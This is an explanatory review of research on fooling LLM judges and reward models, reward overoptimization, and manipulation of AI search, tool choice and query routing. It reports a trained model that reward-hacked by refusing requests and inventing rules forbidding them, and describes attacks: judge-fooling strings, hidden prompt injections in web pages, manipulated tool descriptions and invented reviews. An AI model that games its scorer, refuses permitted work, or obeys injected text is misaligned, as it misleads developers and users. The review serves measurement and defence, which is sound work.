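| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Other researchers had trained Omni-Judge and General-Verifier specifically to check answers, but that training evidently did not cover this case. Zhao and colleagues trained their own judges, called Master-RM, which accepted almost none of the strings.

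The failures are hard to predict across question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 57.7% of the MATH problems but to none in one of the general collections. OpenAI's o1 did worst on school arithmetic, where it accepted one phrase as correct 37.3% of the time, and hardly ever failed on competition problems.

Larger judges were sometimes easier to fool than smaller ones. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest accepted the fewest blank answers, but it was nearly useless as a judge because its verdicts barely agreed with people's. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters judged well and had fairly low false-positive rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

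When the researchers removed the question from the prompt and left only the attempt and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Perhaps a large judge uses the question to solve the problem itself, then matches its own solution to the reference and overlooks the empty attempt. But on one of the general collections the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

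Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts had no consistent effect. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on one general collection from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on school arithmetic from 12.8% to 87.6%.

### Searching for more strings

Ten hand-picked strings cannot show how many others would work. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, automated the search. Their method starts from the fact that a yes-or-no judge computes one number for each verdict, z_Yes and z_No. If only those two verdicts are possible,

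P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(z_No - z_Yes))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. If z_No is 2 higher than z_Yes, the probability of a Yes is about 12%, and the judge rejects the answer. An attacker only has to find a string that moves z_No − z_Yes below zero, even if the answer is unconvincing.

The program takes a question and has the judge model predict how an answer might begin. It keeps the 300 likeliest first tokens and extends them one token at a time, up to seven tokens, keeping fewer candidates as the strings get longer. Then it tests every candidate in the real judging prompt and records which ones change the judge's verdict from No to Yes. This is a white-box attack because the program reads the model's internal numbers.

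The resulting strings look far more natural than those from older optimisation methods. Their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, was between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for the older strings. A language model in training could easily produce the newer strings by chance.

When a string replaced the whole answer, the attack reached a false-positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, across six judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. This rate can be high even if each string rarely works, because a question counts as a failure if any string in the pool gets a Yes, and the pool for one combination held 936 strings. If 300 strings each worked on 1% of questions, independently of one another, 95% of questions would have at least one string that worked. The median rate for a single string was 30.3%,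 but an attacker with one submission would choose an unusually effective string. One everyday word followed by a comma made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the question set.

The researchers also appended the strings to wrong solutions, which is closer to what a cheating student might hand in. The rates dropped, and the judges differed widely.

| Judge | False-positive rate with strings appended to a wrong answer |
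|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.5% |
| Qwen and Gemma judges | at most 23% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR and Master-RM | 0% |

The judges also failed for different reasons. Omni-Judge, which is built on Llama 3, mostly accepted strings that imitate a chat system's formatting codes or the template's headings. After the researchers discarded such strings, its failure rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% in one test in which the string replaced the whole answer. The same filter reduced Qwen3-30B's rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words worked just as well.

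The attack partly transferred to a different kind of scorer. Strings the program found on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also worked on a 70-billion-parameter reward model. In a test with 100 answers, the share of bad answers that scored at least 4 on the reward model's 1-to-5 scale rose from 37.7% to 80.9%.

The two papers report conflicting false-positive rates for the same judges. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the MATH problems. Li, Wu and Liu tried the same ten strings on the same judge and question set and measured 0.00%. The results for Omni-Judge conflict in a similar way. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but a likely cause is a difference in the prompts around the strings. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt template, and an operator who changes the template cannot assume that the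 rate stays the same.

### From tested judges to current ones

Most of these results come from small, open or old models. The newest commercial judge in any of the studies is GPT-5, which Li, Xu and colleagues included. The newest one Zhao and colleagues tested was Claude 4 Sonnet, and *AdvJudge-Zero* tested no proprietary models. Even the 2026 figures for prompt injection are for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024).

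Current frontier models may do better, since commercial judges resisted both blank answers and direct orders more often than most open ones did. Developers can also train new models to reject published strings, so the exact wording of an old attack will probably stop working first.

Li, Xu and colleagues, however, found no consistent advantage for reasoning models or for models with stronger inference. Qwen3-30B is from a later generation than the Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues tested, yet at least one of their ten published strings still worked on it for 79–98% of questions. The underlying problem also remains, because newer judges still receive the operator's instructions and the author's text in one sequence. A new model may be more or less vulnerable than the old percentages suggest, but the same kinds of attack are still worth testing.

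Weak results for small judges also matter because a training run can require millions of verdicts, which gives developers good reason to use a cheap judge even when a stronger one exists. Many users of such judges can measure their exposure to the simplest attack by sending a few hundred empty answers through the template they use and counting how many pass.

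## What happens when models are optimised against a learned scorer?

In the training run that taught a model to write near-empty answers, reinforcement learning favoured whatever the judge scored highly, though nobody was trying to fool it. The same problem can arise with any learned scorer, whether a developer uses it to pick among a model's answers or trains the model on its scores. Both procedures search for high scores, whether or not the answers deserve them.

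### Picking the highest score

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, is the simpler procedure. To see what it does to quality, suppose that

score = quality + error

Let quality and error be independent, and let each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up, so the standard deviation of the score is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer has an average score of

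1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5

Its average quality is only about 1.25. Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average each makes up half of a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of 0 is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Choosing by true quality would have given an answer with a quality of 1.77. The scorer still did better than picking at random, which gives an average quality of 0, but the winner's quality is half its score. With a worse scorer, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, the winner would score 5.6 and have a quality of 0.56.

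Under these assumptions, more answers always improve quality, although the gap between score and quality keeps growing. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.6 and an average quality of 2.3.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If a scorer's errors follow a normal distribution, an error above five standard deviations turns up about once in 3.5 million answers. But suppose one answer in a thousand triggers a fault that adds between 100 and 10,000 points, whatever the answer's quality. A batch of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing such a fault, while a batch of 10,000 contains about ten, and the answer with the largest error gets the highest score. Its expected quality is close to 0, so picking from 10,000 answers gives a worse result than picking from 16.

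*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the scorer's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then as the score an answer must reach rises, its expected quality eventually returns to the average. If the errors are light-tailed instead and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising.

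The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty on the KL divergence, does not rule this out. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Suppose a model behaves as before except that once in 100,000 replies it writes an answer that the scorer overrates by a million points. Its average score rises by 10 points. If the original model wrote such an answer once in a trillion replies, the KL divergence is only about 0.00015, so the penalty is tiny. The theorem proves that such models exist when errors are heavy-tailed, but it does not establish whether training would find one.

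Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores that looked roughly normal. A targeted search for high-scoring text found no way to raise the average reward much at a small KL divergence. A model that produced the search's best text 1% of the time would raise its average reward by 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35, compared with a divergence of 1.84 for picking the best of 16 answers. These results are reassuring about those two models, though light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

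### The curve that rises and falls

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had already measured what happens when optimisation continues for a long time. They needed far more quality judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called it the gold standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold-standard model.

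The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: d(α - βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α - β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how fast further optimisation reduces it. Both differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n - (n - 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would be highest when picking from about 148 answers, and picking from 24 million would be no better than taking the first. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β - 1).

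The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on batches of up to 60,000. It still fitted, so it held well beyond the range of data used to choose it.

Larger proxies had a lower β and reached a higher peak gold score. Enlarging the language model did little to change where the peak occurred. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

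Independent normal errors can't make quality fall, so something else must have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, making an answer longer can keep raising its proxy score after the extra words have stopped helping.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

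### Measurements on newer scorers

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and picked from up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score achievable with each proxy grew in line with √(log M). This formula explained 97–99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones.

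That is very slow growth. In the underlying theory, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only about a tenth. The amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, should grow in proportion to log M under the same theory, because going further risks exploiting the proxy's errors. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as the exact formula, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for that formula.

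The decline also appears on problems with checkable answers, where no gold model has to stand in for the true score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ordinary best-of-n selection first raised and then lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as n increased.

For open-ended questions, developers now often train models against a judge that scores answers using a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. The usual method samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and science questions and used three frontier models as checkers. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many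 all three checkers rejected.

| Training judge | Medical: newly credited criteria that all checkers rejected | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), also from Scale AI, found the same pattern, in which scores rise together and then diverge.

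Training with a stronger judge still left problems. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges for an overall verdict without the rubric, and these judges preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The stronger judge had applied the rubric fairly well, but the rubric left out things that mattered.

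The most worrying result comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Models trained against judges that gave a score straight away eventually got close to the top score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B collapsed. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

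With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold scores rose too, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that a model with 8 billion parameters had learnt to exploit the judges. In the 100 outputs they inspected, it consistently refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. The gold judge also gave these answers high scores, and rewriting its instructions to describe the trick did not help.

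The trick also worked on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. The model scored 89.6%, just below OpenAI's o3. Gao and colleagues had cautioned in 2022 that their curves might not hold once models could manipulate a scorer, which they thought the models of the time were too weak to do. Four years later, a small model did it through trial and error. A rising gold score is therefore poor evidence of quality if the gold scorer shares the training scorer's weakness.

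### Length, lists, confidence and flattery

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the bias part during training. A bias towards long answers, for example, pushes the model in the same direction at every step, so its effects accumulate, whereas random noise favours one answer now and another later.

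*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured such biases by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature and change as little else as possible. The scorers preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features tested, the scorers disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. Commercial models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

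People liked lists too, so not every such preference is a mistake. The reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of the pairs involving lists. The mismatch was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, so the preference for lists had at least some basis in the data.

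*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. When a correct answer began with a phrase of doubt, the models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated without a hedge to the same answer with one. Training a model against such a scorer would teach it to sound confident whether or not it knew the answer.

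To test for flattery, the researchers used only questions on which the reward model picked the right answer when the user made no suggestion. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the reward models favoured the answer that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can introduce new errors, because length is sometimes a sign of quality. The oldest of the five models favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which two corrections for length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on questions where people favoured the longer answer.

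### How this differs from an attack

Training against a learned scorer exploits the same weaknesses as a deliberate attack and can produce similar tricks. The 8-billion-parameter model marked a false end to its answer and then added wording the judge favoured, much like the trick written by hand for the null model.

An attacker with a judge's parameters can search for strings that no model would ever write. Best-of-n selection can only pick from what the model already writes, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce a trick after the model has happened to produce it. Gibberish strings are therefore mainly a danger from attackers, while ordinary phrases, false confidence and needless length can come from attackers, selection or training.

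An attacker may submit only one answer, but a model trained into a bad habit repeats it, and its developer can read as many answers as necessary. Refusals that cite invented rules are obvious after a few pages. A model that has become slightly wordier or more agreeable is harder to catch because each answer looks normal, so the developer has to compare many of them with the original model's. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model, so there the developer compares the answers the scorer picked with those it rejected.

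The training score does not show when the checkers' scores start to fall. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at or near the end, even in the two with the weaker judge, where the checkers' scores had peaked much earlier.

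## How can pages, products and tools be written so that a language model ranks them first?

An AI search engine answers a shopper with a few recommendations instead of a page of links. Sellers write much of the text it reads, and some now write for the language model as well as for the customer. This is usually called generative engine optimization (GEO).

### From a query to a recommendation

Suppose someone asks for a light camera for travelling. The system sends search queries to an ordinary search engine, which retrieves perhaps ten pages or product listings. A reranker, usually a smaller model, scores each one against the request and passes on the best five. A large language model then reads these and writes an answer that recommends some products and cites its sources. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical arrangement,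 though some systems skip the reranker.

An author can try to influence each step. To reach the candidate list, a page needs the keywords, links and reputation that ordinary search engines reward. To stay on it after reranking, the page has to match the request closely. In the last step, the model's prompt includes the page's text alongside the text of competing pages. The author can use that text to give the model arguments or instructions, much as a submitted answer can include them for a judge.

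A change that helps at one step can hurt at another. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models rank lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and also scored the items with a reranker, which rates each one separately. In a ten-item list, adding quotations to a description raised the item about 0.9 places when Llama-3.1-8B did the ranking, but lowered it about 0.9 places with the reranker. Opening the description with a summary raised the item 0.7 places with Llama and 2.6 with the reranker. The researchers tested only one reranker, but if a reranker drops a page, the language model never ranks it.

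The order in which products are retrieved also affects how a language model ranks them. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, gave four language models lists of ten products in the order Amazon's search returned them. The models mostly kept that order, and the product listed last never reached the top five. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, gave GPT-4o-mini lists from the same collection, and it ranked the last product in the top three for 7.1% of queries. Ordinary search optimisation therefore still helps, even when a language model produces the final ranking.

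### Adding quotations, citations and statistics

The mildest method is to rewrite a page in a style that language models tend to favour. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced GEO in 2023, tried nine such rewrites, such as adding quotations, citations or statistics. According to Yu and colleagues, the best rewrite raised a source's visibility in generated answers by up to about 40%. Visibility means how prominent the source is within the answer, not its place in a ranked list.

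Gains in rank have been smaller. Yu and colleagues tested each of the nine rewrites on the last product in 480 Amazon lists. Depending on the method, the product moved up in 11–16% of cases and ended in the top three in 7–9%, hardly more than the 7.1% with its original text. Nimase and colleagues found more benefit. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding quotations, citations or statistics moved an item up 0.8 to 0.9 places on average in a ten-item list. One likely reason is that Nimase and colleagues shuffled each list ten times, while Yu and colleagues always left the target last, and a ranker that follows the given order tends to keep it there.

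Newer methods use software agents to learn what a particular search engine prefers. Li, Shao and colleagues tested seven methods, old and new, on five recent models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On average, 50.3% of answers used the rewritten page as a supporting source. Many of those answers would have used the original page anyway, since the reranker kept five of only ten candidate pages, so the figure doesn't measure how much the rewriting helped.

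### Hidden orders to the search engine

A seller can also put a prompt injection in the page. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tried this on the live versions of Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They made 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news sites. Some pages held an injection in tiny white letters on a white background, as spammers once did to hide keywords.

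Bing recommended an invented camera with a prompt injection 2.5 times as often as a comparable camera without one. Before the attack, Bing had always recommended both, so the attacker gained because Bing recommended the rival less often. When the invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the injection raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

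Demoting a competitor is hard in ordinary search, where Nestaas and colleagues knew of no clear way to do it except removing links to the competitor's page. With a language model, someone can write on a page that a rival is unsafe, or instruct the model to leave it out. In one test, the researchers injected text into an unrelated page telling Bing to cite an invented newspaper and no other news source. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95–100% for injections on the promoted page. It worked best when the unrelated page was the last search result. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer did not mention the page that held the injection, so the newspaper's owner could have denied involvement.

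In most of these tests, the researchers asked the search engine to look at their own website, which a real shopper would not do. To check that the results did not depend on this, they added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about their work. When asked general questions about the laboratory, both services repeated the claim and often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, even though it was the top search result.

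The researchers reported the problem to the companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building more protection. The versions they tested are now more than two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the current ones.

### Arguments and reviews optimised against a ranker

Jin and colleagues' method, CORE, uses an argument instead of a command. A language model writes a case for putting the target product first, and a program appends it to the product's description and has the target system rank the list. If the result is too far from the ranking the attacker wants, another model revises the text and the program tries again. This black-box attack needs only the rankings. In a second version, the argument is a customer review describing a purchase that never happened. A third version uses a copy of Llama-3.1-8B as a surrogate and searches for a short string of tokens.

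Jin and colleagues tested CORE on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, each time trying to promote the last of ten products. The best version of CORE put that product first in 80.3% of trials on average across 15 product categories. They also asked 20 people to identify the manipulated descriptions. The success rates in this table are ranges across the four models for home and kitchen products.

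| Text added to the description | Product ranked first | Average perplexity | People judged it manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 30 | 12.0% |
| Optimised string | 30.5–34.0% | about 1,500 | 98.5% |
| Argument | 77.0–83.5% | 68–75 | 62.1% |
| Invented review | 78.5–83.5% | about 32 | 18.4% |

Almost everybody noticed the strings. The invented reviews worked much better, and people suspected them only slightly more often than untouched descriptions.

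Yu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on CORE, ran its code against GPT-4o-mini with at most five revisions per text. Their attacks put the target first less often than in the original study, in 32.8% of cases with arguments and 55.6% with reviews. One appended review moved a valve hose, a car part, from tenth place to first. The review told a story of trying several brands, criticised named competitors, and ended with a verdict. The lower rates may be due to the different model, or to the web pages that made up a sixth of the test. Both studies gave the model a fixed list of ten items, so they tested only the last step of AI search. On the live web, a seller would first have to get the item onto the list.

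### Fifteen methods in one test

Researchers usually test a new method with their own products, prompt and ranker, which makes the results hard to compare. Nimase and colleagues put 15 methods through the same test, with 729 target items from five data sets. (Aggarwal and colleagues' set of test queries is also called GEO-bench but is a separate project.) They measured

rank gain = (old rank - new rank) / (number of items - 1)

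A gain of 1 means a jump from last place to first. In a ten-item list, a gain of 0.1 is worth 0.9 places.

The methods differ in what the attacker can use. STS, RAF and StealthRank are white-box methods that optimise a string. The researchers withheld the ranker's exact prompt from these methods, reasoning that a platform would keep it private. TAP is a black-box search in which a language model proposes sentences to add, the live ranker scores them, and the search continues from the best ones. It uses an average of 74 trial rankings per item. Zero-Shot prompts a model for one persuasive addition without using the ranker. The other ten methods are rewriting styles, and the table includes the six strongest.

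The researchers also tried two filters, one that looks for promotional words and a judge that decides whether a description contains text meant to influence a ranking system. At the threshold they used, the judge flags 6% of original descriptions. The last column shows the average gain that remains if the platform restores the original text whenever either filter flags an edit.

| Method | Rank gain | Items moved to first place | Flagged by the judge | Gain after both filters |
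|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS (30 items only) | 0.013 | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 6% | 55% | -0.003 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Zero-Shot | 0.053 | 7% | 15% | 0.030 |
| TAP, Llama-8B writing | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen-14B writing | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 0.081 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.015 |
| Quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 76% | 0.007 |
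| Citations | 0.098 | 12% | 63% | 0.023 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 10% | 74% | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.043 |
| Opening summary | 0.079 | 15% | 18% | 0.046 |

Knowing the ranker's parameters helped attackers less than testing attempts on it. The white-box strings barely worked under an unfamiliar prompt, and rewrites by a model that had never seen the ranker did better. TAP produced the largest gain, but its lead over the combined rewrite was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A white-box attacker who also knew the prompt might do much better, but Nimase and colleagues did not test this.

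The best method gained an average of only 1.6 places in a ten-item list. GPT-4o-mini was harder to influence than the open models, and no method gained more than 0.9 places with it. Results varied widely between data sets. TAP had a gain of 0.32 on one set, while no method exceeded 0.07 on another.

How researchers run a test can affect the measured gain more than the choice of method does. When Nimase and colleagues scored a set of StealthRank texts with StealthRank's own evaluation program, the average gain was 0.25, compared with 0.05 under the shared test. The two tests formatted the prompt, listed the products and worded the query differently, and the shared test also took the median over ten product orders.

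This may explain a conflict with the CORE study, in which Jin and colleagues found that StealthRank and RAF put a product first on GPT-4o in 42% and 44% of trials, compared with 34% for TAP. Nimase and colleagues found TAP well ahead of both on GPT-4o-mini. Both teams built their texts with Llama-3.1-8B and then used them on an OpenAI model, so the transfer between models can't alone explain the opposite rankings. CORE was not among the 15 methods, so nobody knows how much of its 80% success rate would hold up in the shared test.

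### When every seller does it

Suppose two camera sellers each appear in 80% of an AI search engine's answers when neither plants an instruction for the model. If one plants an instruction, it appears in 95% and its rival in 20%. If both do, the instructions conflict and each seller appears in 40%. Each seller does better by planting an instruction, whatever the other does, but both then end up at 40% instead of 80%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

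The numbers are invented, but Nestaas and colleagues found the same pattern with four competing pages on Bing and on Perplexity. Each additional seller gained by attacking, however many others already were, but when all four attacked, all were recommended less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, which Perplexity offered at the time, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several injections.

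The shopper also loses, because the answer no longer depends on the cameras themselves. If sellers rewrite their descriptions instead of injecting prompts, their efforts may cancel out, since only one product in a list of ten can come first, however many quotations the descriptions contain.

An operator can change the incentives by removing the sellers it catches planting instructions, even if it misses some. Suppose it catches half of them, and an honest seller goes back to 80% once a cheating rival is removed. Planting then earns at most half of 95%, or 47.5%, while honesty earns at least the average of 20% and 80%, or 50%.

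### Agents that choose tools

An AI agent often has to pick a tool before it can act, such as one of several services that look up flights. It chooses by reading descriptions that the tools' developers write, so a developer can edit a description to get more traffic, just as a seller edits a product listing.

Nestaas and colleagues tested this with flight and news tools, then called plugins, on GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models chose an edited tool up to 7.2 times as often as a comparable competitor, and in some cases the edits raised a tool's selection rate from 0% to over 90%. Ordinary praise, such as calling a tool the best source of news, was not enough, but wildly exaggerated claims about the tool or its rivals worked even without an instruction to choose it. A filter that checks only for commands would therefore miss these claims.

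Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reacted differently when several tools had manipulated descriptions. Claude normally preferred a neutral tool that collected news from many providers. One manipulated description could change that, but when there were several, Claude went back to the neutral tool or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo, which could pick several tools at once, mostly ignored the neutral one. Each single-source tool was chosen more often when its description was manipulated, but all of them were chosen less often when several descriptions were.

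Both models are long out of date, and current agents may choose more carefully, but the consequences of a bad choice have probably grown. A shopper can decide not to buy a recommended camera, whereas an agent immediately calls the tool it chose and passes it the user's request. The user often can't see why the agent chose that tool.

### Defences built for AI search

Li, Shao and colleagues cite a 2026 study of deployed AI search engines by Chen and colleagues, *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. In that study, the retrieval stage filtered out traditional search spam, but manipulation aimed at the language model still worked. This is to be expected, because the retrieval stage relies on search engines that have filtered spam for decades, while the language model stage is new.

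Voting among sources can protect some answers. If nine pages name one president and a tenth names another, the system can go with the nine. Nestaas and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to apply voting to recommendations, where the model must choose among pages that each promote a different product.

*SCI-Defense* looks for persuasion. A judge reads every listing and gives it a score from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, popularity, urgency, comparison with rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. The strongest device nearly always decides the result. If its score m is at least 0.65, the listing's overall score is at least

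0.5 + 0.6 × (m - 0.65)

The judge gives scores in steps of 0.1. A device scored 0.7 produces an overall score of 0.53, and one scored 0.8 produces 0.59. The threshold is 0.55, so a single device scored 0.8 flags a listing. The system then moves the listing to the bottom and records the reason so the seller can appeal.

SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of CORE's arguments and 96.2% of its reviews, and it flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. Paraphrasing every listing, or cutting each to 500 characters, also blocked most attacks, but pushed 4.0–4.5% of honest listings out of the top three, while SCI-Defense pushed out 0.6%.

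CORE's texts are also easy to spot by their length. The median attacked description had 4,444 characters, against 1,240 for honest ones, and a simple length check did almost as well overall as the judge. Yu and colleagues therefore shortened the attacks to the length of honest descriptions. The length check then stopped working, and so did most of the attacks. At its normal threshold, SCI-Defense caught few of the attacks that still succeeded.

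The defence also tends to miss text that doesn't argue. One attack listed every possible user and use of a product. The defence caught 0.8% of these texts, although they improved the product's rank in 17.5% of queries. It caught 70% of rewrites with invented quotations but only 3% of those with added statistics. Even a false-positive rate of 1.2% would wrongly flag 12,000 listings in a catalogue of a million honest ones.

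Li, Shao and colleagues defend both the reranker and the language model. They train the reranker on examples in which the original page and another relevant page should both rank above the rewritten version. They also add a list of lessons from earlier successes and failures to the language model's prompt. The share of answers that used the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, and the use of other pages did not fall. A perplexity filter left the share at 50.0%, and a general warning in the prompt cut it only to 47.0%. The training examples came from three GEO methods, and the defence also worked against four others.

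The defence achieved this low figure by learning to reject accurate pages because of how they were written, since the rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals. The test did not include pages that a language model had merely tidied up for an honest owner. If the reranker has learnt to recognise a language model's style, those pages would also lose their place in the answers.

Neither team let an attacker optimise text against the finished defence, and *SCI-Defense* relies on a judge, which crafted text can also fool.

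### Where honest optimisation ends

Researchers don't agree on whether ordinary GEO rewriting is manipulation. Nimase and colleagues classify added quotations, citations and statistics as "white-hat" methods. Yu and colleagues count these additions as manipulation because the model that does the rewriting makes things up. They accept only changes of style, such as simpler wording. Li, Shao and colleagues judge by the author's intent, so they can count a page as an attack even if every fact on it is true.

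There is a reasonable case for tolerating these methods. Nestaas and colleagues note that search optimisers have always matched their pages to what people search for, and that search engines consider this good practice. A plain description of what a product does helps shoppers as well as the model. Jin and colleagues add that small businesses at the bottom of the search results have almost no chance of being recommended, however good their products are. But large companies can use the same methods, and inventing customer reviews is dishonest for a business of any size.

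The argument for treating these techniques strictly is that they don't improve the product. Any rewrite that lifts a page above its true value is spam under Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition. But an operator can't observe a page's true value or its author's intent.

A more practical test is whether the text is true and visible to readers. An instruction in invisible letters has no honest use, and an operator can ask a seller for the source of an expert's quote. Exaggeration is harder to police. Nestaas and colleagues give the example of a shop that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones because people search for those words. An operator could check the prices, but there is no agreed way to check which phone is best. Sellers also made such claims long before language models read them.

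## How can a query be written to change which model answers it?

A user can edit an easy query so that it looks hard and goes to a better model, much as a seller can edit a page to rank higher in an AI search engine.

### A score and a threshold

A typical router gives each query x a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold τ:

S(x) ≥ τ: send the query to the expensive (strong) model

S(x) < τ: send the query to the cheap (weak) model

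Depending on the design, the score estimates how hard the query is or how likely the strong model is to give the better answer. To set the threshold τ, the operator scores a sample of typical queries and chooses the value exceeded by the share that should reach the strong model. If that share is half, τ is the median score.

Setting a threshold from sample queries works only if the sample resembles the real traffic. Shafran and colleagues found that a threshold chosen to send half of ordinary chat queries to the strong model sent about 98% of school maths and multiple-choice questions there. A router can therefore cost far more than intended even when no one is attacking it.

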